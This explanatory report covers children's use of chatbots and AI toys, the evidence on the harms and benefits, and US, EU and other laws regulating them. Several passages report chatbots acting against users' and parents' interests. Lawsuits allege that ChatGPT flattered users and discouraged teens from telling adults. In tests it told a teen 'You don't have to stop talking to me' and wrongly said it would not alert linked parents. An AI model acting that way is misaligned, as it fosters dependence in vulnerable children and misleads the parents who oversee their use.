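Chatbots may also respond badly because nothing indicates that the user is a child. In Arif and colleagues' test, 88% of answers to prompts that gave no sign of the user's age were unsuited to a seven- to 11-year-old's stage of development. Stating that the user was a child of that age raised the models' average score by 1.67 points on a five-point scale. Scoring models on suitability for children without giving the user's age is a little unfair, but children often don't mention their age.

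All of this evidence is about the replies themselves. *DistressBench* (2026), another test of how LLMs respond in a crisis, states that it does not measure real-world harm, and the other tests don't either. They used simulated or invented questions, so they can't show whether a bad reply left a child worse off or a good one led her to get help.

### Harm without misunderstanding

The main objection to focusing on what children believe is that people who know a chatbot is a machine still become attached to it. Mock and colleagues cite studies in which adults formed attachment-like relationships with chatbots, and experiments in which emotionally supportive conversations affected how much people preferred AI company. The adolescents who preferred a caring chatbot also knew it was a machine, and telling children that a robot had no feelings did not always make them feel less close to it.

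Age might still matter for reasons other than understanding. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), child-development experts say teenagers are particularly vulnerable because their brains are still developing. If so, a 14-year-old could understand a chatbot as well as her mother does and still find it harder to stop talking to it.

The objection seems right about emotional dependence. It is weaker for the other risks, because a teenager who would never call ChatGPT alive may still be mistaken about who can read her messages or how often its answers are wrong. These mistakes matter more to whether she shares secrets or believes false information than any belief about whether it has feelings.

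Misunderstanding may also make young children more dependent. A girl who thinks her toy bear gets lonely may refuse to stay the night with a friend. It could also give a child false security. If she thinks the bear has understood her problem and will do something about it, she may not tell anybody else.

Both ideas are plausible but untested. Researchers could compare children who are equally fond of the same toy but disagree about whether it gets lonely. If the belief matters, children who hold it should find it harder to leave the toy behind. If it doesn't, correcting it will do little good, and changing the toy so that it stops asking the child to stay would make more sense.

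### What the lawsuits allege

Court filings describe some of the most serious outcomes, but their claims are allegations until tested in court. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to MarketBeat, she alleged that a chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks.

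On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust, for instance by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with parents, friends or the authorities (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). If this is true, it is evidence that ChatGPT gives bad replies about secrets and contact with people, but it would not by itself show that teenagers withdrew from their families as a result.

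The eight suits are not independent accounts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, share the same counsel and use long identical passages.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. In August it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections. Fortune notes that all of the allegations may predate it, but the states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

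The states are suing under consumer-protection laws, so the cases mainly concern what OpenAI built and what it told the public. A court could rule against the company without deciding whether any teenager mistook ChatGPT for a person.

### Testing the benefits in the same way

Claims about benefits also often skip steps between use and benefit. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a single week. This figure measures what teenagers do, without distinguishing a girl who asks for a hint about an equation from one who asks for a finished essay.

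When children ask a chatbot to do their homework, it often gives them the finished essay. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes 80 runs in which testers asked the teen version of ChatGPT to do homework with its tutoring mode switched off. ChatGPT suggested the tutoring mode in 91% of the runs but completed the assignment in all 80. Trials of AI tutors have found results ranging from a substantial gain to lower grades.

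One of Kurian's examples of AI as an ally for children is machine learning that helps reunite missing children with their families. This could be a great benefit, but the child doesn't have to talk to the system, so the example is not an argument for chatbots or talking toys.

A false belief could increase a benefit. A shy boy may practise speaking longer with a talking toy bear if he thinks it enjoys listening. But he could lose this benefit when he learns that it doesn't, and he might feel deceived. Most of the better-supported benefits don't carry this risk. For example, a child can learn from a smart speaker's questions about a story without thinking that it cares about her answers.

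### A talking toy for a four-year-old

Suppose a four-year-old girl has a talking bear, and an older cousin has been hurting her. She probably thinks the bear can hear and understand her, since most five- and six-year-olds in one study thought an LLM character could. She may also think it will tell her mother, though researchers don't seem to have asked children about this.

It is less certain that she would confide in the bear, since the experiments on telling secrets to robots involved no real secrets.

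The bear might well respond badly if she did. The AI toy Gabbo misheard a sad three-year-old and answered cheerfully. Arif and colleagues also examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or another relative might be causing harm. Of these, 24.6% suggested turning to an unsuitable relative, and only 30.8% clearly recommended an adult who was not involved. These were written questions suited to older children, so the figures may not apply to a toy, which could do worse if it misheard small children or better if it always said "Tell a grown-up you trust."

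The most worrying outcome is that the girl feels she has now told somebody and says nothing more, in which case her misunderstanding would contribute directly to the harm. But a four-year-old usually has people nearby, and her mother might overhear her telling the bear something she would never have said to an adult. So the toy could delay help or bring it sooner, depending partly on whether she plays with it alone.

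Shah and Murphy-Reuter suggest that a toy with a flat battery should send the child to a trusted adult instead of asking her to find the charger. A toy could do the same when a child says somebody has hurt her. This wouldn't require her to understand what the toy is.

### A general chatbot for a fourteen-year-old

Suppose a 14-year-old boy has fallen out with his friends and spends his evenings telling ChatGPT about it. He knows it is a machine, but he may still rely on it too much. Common Sense Media found that 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to MarketBeat.

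A teenager who starts to sound desperate will probably get a reply that is sensible in some ways. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran the same mental-health prompts before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. Child psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. For these prompts, the share of replies that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, and clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. But the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Almost all of the earlier replies asked at least one question, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% of the later ones did. The later replies also required roughly a tenth-grade reading level, which is above that of many 14-year-olds.

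ChatGPT responded differently when the problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT itself. When testers described danger from another person, it reliably suggested an adult who could help. When they said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply could make a teenager more likely to become dependent on ChatGPT, even one who understands what it is.

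He could also be mistaken about his privacy. In one test, ChatGPT said it wouldn't contact parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. His parents could wrongly assume that an alert would reach them in a crisis. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts and triggered no alerts, though older accounts produced a few.

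OpenAI disputes the result about alerts, telling ABC News that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The institute says some accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI says are necessary. The institute also accepts that the underlying model may have changed between its two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not explain every difference. ABC News also reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI.

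Reminding this boy that ChatGPT is a machine would probably change little, because he already knows. It would be more useful for him to know who can see his messages, and for his parents to know that the absence of an alert doesn't mean he is all right. Whether ChatGPT helps or harms him depends largely on what he would have done without it. If he would otherwise have told nobody, its advice to talk to his father may help him, provided he takes it, but if he would have phoned his cousin, the evenings with ChatGPT may have replaced that conversation.

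## Laws and product standards compared with the developmental evidence

A law can try to correct what a child believes about a chatbot, change what the chatbot tells her, or keep her away from it. Lawmakers have been trying all of these, especially in the United States. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills about chatbots in 37 states this year. These are the main measures as of December 2026:

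| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Requires notices, break reminders and a suicide protocol |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed September 2026, main duties from July 2027 | Restricts what chatbots may tell children, sets defaults that only parents can change, requires audits |
| California SB 867 | Signed September 2026, expires January 2031 | Bans the sale and manufacture of chatbot toys |
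| California AB 1064 | Vetoed October 2025 | Would have barred children from chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms |
| US GUARD Act | Pending | Would ban AI companions for under-18s |
| US CHATBOT Act | Pending | Would require parental consent and offer family accounts |
| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting vulnerability since February 2025, disclosure duty from August 2026 | Covers AI systems in general, including those children use |

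### How California's rules changed

SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user they are talking to AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

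Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on the same day that he vetoed the stricter AB 1064. Newsday (2025) reports that he feared AB 1064 might lead to a total ban for minors. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI, but they dropped it after other child-safety groups criticised both the measure and the process. SB 1119 built on that proposal and passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

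The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so the old reminders may stop being compulsory six months before the new ones start, unless another law covers that period.

Federal bills are further from becoming law. The House passed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package, by 267 votes to 117 in June, but *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the House and Senate as at an impasse over which proposals to support. In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously in April, and the Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act in August.

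Other countries have used different routes:

- Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend its rules on illegal content to other chatbots.
- Australian industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbots to protect minors from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.
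- China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The draft would require a guardian's consent before a minor used AI for emotional companionship, and a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

### Notices that the user is talking to AI

Disclosure rules are based on the assumption that users might mistake a machine for a person and would behave more sensibly if they knew what it was. SB 243's general rule, which SB 1119 keeps, requires a notice only if "a reasonable person" would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The EU AI Act similarly requires no notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI, although its preamble says providers should take account of users who are vulnerable because of their age.

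The general California rule may not require a talking teddy bear to disclose that it isn't human, because the bear would probably not fool a reasonable adult. Such a notice would also do little to correct young children's more common mistake. Few of them call a smart speaker human, but they often say that machines have feelings, and a child who knows that the bear isn't human may still think it is lonely.

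SB 1119 goes further. It requires a notice "in language and a format appropriate to a child", repeated during long conversations. But it defines a child as anyone under 18, so the same duty covers children who need very different notices. Suppose that a chatbot displays "You are chatting with AI, not a human" to a five-year-old girl and a 15-year-old boy:

| Step | Five-year-old girl | 15-year-old boy |
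|---|---|---|
| Can they read it? | Probably not, and a toy may have no screen | Yes, though he may ignore a message he has often seen |
| Can they understand it? | Perhaps "not a human", but probably not "AI" | Yes, and he almost certainly knew already |
| Does it correct a likely mistake? | Only if she thought it was a person | No, because he may be mistaken about privacy or accuracy instead |
| Can they act on it? | It doesn't tell her what to do | It doesn't tell him what to do either |

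Reading the notice aloud would solve only the girl's first problem. In van Straten's experiment, an adult told eight- and nine-year-olds about the robot's limits 14 times, so a single sentence from a toy may have much less effect on a five-year-old. She might also take "I'm not a human" as a fact about a character, as she would if a puppet said it was a dragon.

A more useful notice for a child would say what to do, for example, "I'm a toy with a computer inside. If you're sad or somebody hurts you, tell a grown-up." She could follow this advice without understanding what AI is. Researchers would have to test whether she would remember it when she was upset.

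The boy would benefit more from knowing who can find out what he writes. SB 1119 requires operators to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects a risk to their safety. The GUARD Act would also require chatbots to say regularly that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. That reminder might help the boy judge a particular answer, but the five-year-old probably wouldn't know what "psychological services" are.

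The timing of notices matters too. SB 243's reminder comes after three hours, and Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) describes a similar federal proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act. In most of the experiments on talking machines, children spent less than an hour with them, so they would not have seen the reminder. The original GUARD Act required a notice every 30 minutes, but the version in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) requires one only at the start of each conversation. Children are more likely to see frequent notices, but such notices are also easier to ignore and may upset a lonely child.

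In its guidance on AI and children, UNICEF also asks for explanations in language that children can understand. A company could check whether children understood a notice by asking them afterwards whether the toy can feel sad, who might hear a secret, and what they would do if somebody hurt them. SB 1119 requires operators to test their interfaces with children and parents every two years, but only to ensure that people can find and use the safety features, so a company could pass even if five-year-olds didn't understand its notice.

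### Age limits and age checks

The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for everyone under 18. It defines these as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction by showing affection, responding to emotional disclosures, or presenting themselves as a lasting character. Companies could face fines of up to $250,000 per offence for knowingly or recklessly offering chatbots that push minors towards suicide or violence, or engage them in sexually explicit conduct.

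An age limit doesn't depend on a child understanding the machine, but its supporters need to explain why they chose a particular age. Research on children's understanding gives little support for 18. The degree to which children attribute minds to machines falls most clearly between about four and seven, and the evidence after that is mixed. Supporters of a limit at 18 therefore need a different reason, such as emotional dependence among teenagers who already understand what a chatbot is.

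The American Psychological Association's 2025 advisory on AI and adolescents supports special protections for adolescents, including reminders that they are talking to a machine, but warns that age is an imperfect guide to maturity. Supporters of a fixed age limit can reply that societies set ages for driving and drinking without evidence that maturity changes suddenly at those ages. That is a fair reply, but the evidence on how alcohol and cars affect teenagers is much stronger than the evidence on AI companions.

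Companies also set different age limits. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 for ChatGPT, Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. These rules apply to a company's own app and may not cover products that other companies build on the same model. Three-year-olds, for instance, played with Gabbo, a toy that contained an OpenAI chatbot.

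Any limit also needs a way to determine age, which affects adults too. Under the GUARD Act, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, for example with a government ID or information from a bank. The bill would require companies to collect as little of this data as possible, encrypt it and delete it when they no longer needed it. These rules would reduce the privacy risk but not remove it, because companies would still have to collect sensitive information. The committee narrowed the original bill, which also required age checks for general chatbots, so fewer people would be affected. Civil liberties and privacy groups still criticised the bill's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

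California's method is less intrusive. Under a law described in MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*, operating systems and app stores ask for a user's age at account setup, then tell apps which of four age brackets the user is in. Under SB 1119, chatbot operators can use this information or give every user the protections meant for children. The second option requires no age check, but it also restricts adults.

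The signal is only as accurate as the age somebody entered, so a four-year-old using her father's tablet may be identified as an adult. Its youngest bracket covers everyone under 13, even though most of the documented changes in how children understand machines happen between ages four and 12. The bracket alone is not enough to determine whether a chatbot should give a spoken warning suitable for a preschooler or a written one suitable for a 12-year-old.

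### Rules about what a chatbot may tell a child

SB 1119 requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from, among other things, claiming to a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in her, discouraging her from taking breaks, encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging her from telling an adult about a health or safety concern. These rules protect a child whether or not she understands the machine, so they suit both five-year-olds and teenagers better than a notice does.

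Some of these rules also seem achievable. In Mock and colleagues' tests, giving chatbots instructions for teenage users made them much less likely to encourage emotional dependence, but no better at responding to indirect signs of suicide risk. SB 1119 requires a chatbot company to alert a linked parent or offer direct access to a crisis line if it determines that a child is in "credible and imminent" danger, so the duty won't help a child whose hints the system doesn't recognise.

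A ban on claiming emotions could also make toys worse at pretending. If a girl asks a toy to play a sad dragon, a cautious company might treat "I'm sad because I lost my egg" as a forbidden claim and make the toy as literal as Gabbo was when it refused an imaginary present. It would be better to let the toy play a sad dragon and have it answer truthfully if the girl asks whether it is really sad.

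The EU's rule is broader but harder to apply. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company doesn't have to intend the distortion. But to act against a toy that says it will be lonely, a regulator would have to connect the toy's words to a change in children's behaviour and a likely serious harm. Evidence that children believe the toy would not be enough, and there is little research on either link. Under California's ban on claiming emotion, a public prosecutor can act without proof of what the claim did to a child.

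### Parental controls

Parental controls depend on an adult understanding the product and supervising its use. Under SB 1119, push notifications and memory of past conversations are off by default, and children are limited to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings. A child whose parents haven't linked an account keeps the protective settings, whether her parents are busy or don't know that she uses the chatbot.

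Default protections have an important advantage over controls that parents have to find and switch on. Parents report much less chatbot use by their children than the children themselves report, and a control doesn't help if parents don't know they need it. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for a minor's account and put minors on the strongest safety settings by default (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

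Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects that the bill imposes a single approach to parenting. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards to blanket bans, age verification and content restrictions. Defaults that parents can change partly answer Mullin's objection, since families can still make different choices. But a 15-year-old who can't ask a parent for permission, perhaps because they need help with a problem the parent is causing, has less choice under any system that depends on parents.

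SB 1119 addresses this danger in one case, when a child threatens suicide. A company should not notify a parent of the threat if doing so risks serious harm to the child. The company may find it hard to judge that risk from a chat, especially if the child hasn't explained why she is afraid of her father. The law also allows the company to give her direct access to a crisis line instead, which doesn't require it to decide whether her parents are safe.

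Lawmakers have also disagreed about memory. In the debate on the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would restrict how long companies keep memories of children's conversations, Senator Ted Cruz argued that parents should be able to choose longer retention because memory helps with activities such as language learning. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was risky for children, Liu reports. Both have a point, since children get frustrated when toys forget their names, but a toy can remember that a girl is learning French without storing her family troubles. California's law partly allows for this distinction by excluding some information, such as educational preferences, from its definition of persistent memory.

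### Pausing the sale of AI toys

Until 1 January 2031, SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys for under-16s that contain a companion chatbot, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). Families can keep toys they already own. The ban rests on the assumption that AI toys are too poorly understood for companies to keep selling them while the state writes better rules. Senator Steve Padilla's office said a pause would allow time to build a "robust regulatory framework", and cited toys that discussed sex or told children where to find matches and knives.

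The main drawback of the pause is that children lose whatever benefits the toys might have. That loss may be small, because the best evidence that preschoolers learn from talking machines comes from a study of a smart speaker reading a story, not a toy that offers friendship. SB 867 exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce emotional responses, so the speaker in that study would probably still be legal. According to the California Legislature's *SB 867*, retailers' and civil justice associations opposed the pause. They could reasonably answer that nobody has tested the newer toys well enough to know what benefits children will miss.

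The pause might also make chatbot toys harder to test. The law bans making them as well as selling them, and it has no exemption for research. A Californian university could therefore break the law by building one for an experiment, even though legislators might need the results before 2031. Researchers could still work in another state or study toys that families already own, but an explicit exemption would be simpler.

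What the ban covers may matter as much as how long it lasts. It includes a plush bear that becomes a child's friend, but the same character on a tablet isn't a toy under the law and would fall under SB 1119. A manufacturer might also remove a toy's memory and argue that it can no longer sustain a relationship. This could reduce some privacy risks, but the toy might still respond badly to a sad child or tell her that it loves her.

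### Testing and labels

American toy-safety rules mostly concern physical hazards such as choking and toxic materials. Senator Tammy Duckworth's Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act, which the Commerce Committee also approved in August, would commission a national study of the emotional, mental and social risks. Under the EU's new toy safety regulation, which applies from 2030, manufacturers will have to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health.

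In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess their companion chatbots' effects on children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer. The inquiry imposes no rules on products, but the companies may hold evidence that academic researchers lack, such as how long children talk to the chatbots and what makes them return.

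From July 2027, SB 1119 requires operators to assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. Independent audits start by 2029, but companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. This exemption partly addresses trade groups' complaints about the burden on start-ups. The pause on chatbot toys ends a year before the exemption, so exempt toy companies could sell these toys for young children throughout 2031 without an independent audit.

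The Cambridge researchers who observed children with Gabbo want safety kitemarks, which show that a product meets a recognised standard. They also recommend clear privacy policies, limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, and tighter control over other companies' access to AI models. They say manufacturers should test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. The University of Cambridge reports that nearly half of the early-years practitioners they surveyed did not know where to find reliable information about AI safety for young children, and 69% said the sector needed more guidance.

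A label on an AI toy is for parents, since a three-year-old can't use one, and how useful it is depends on what the standard measures. Testers could check whether recordings leave the toy, whether the toy claims to love the child, and how it responds when a small child mumbles "I'm sad". They could not yet certify that a toy is good for a child's language or friendships, because the necessary studies don't exist. A vague "AI-safe" label might lead parents to assume that these benefits have been shown, and to leave a child alone with the toy more often.

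Unlike a conventional toy, an AI toy can also change after it has passed testing, because an update that replaces its language model could change every answer it gives. A useful kitemark would name the version tested and expire after a major update. Testers would then need to repeat the test conversations, preferably using recordings of young children, since a model that responds well to typed sentences may still mishear a three-year-old.

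The researchers also suggest that parents play with AI toys alongside their children and keep the toys in shared family spaces. An adult could then step in if the toy misunderstood the child or the child misunderstood the toy. This would cost nothing, but parents would have one more thing to supervise, and many will have bought the toy to keep a child occupied while they do chores such as cooking.
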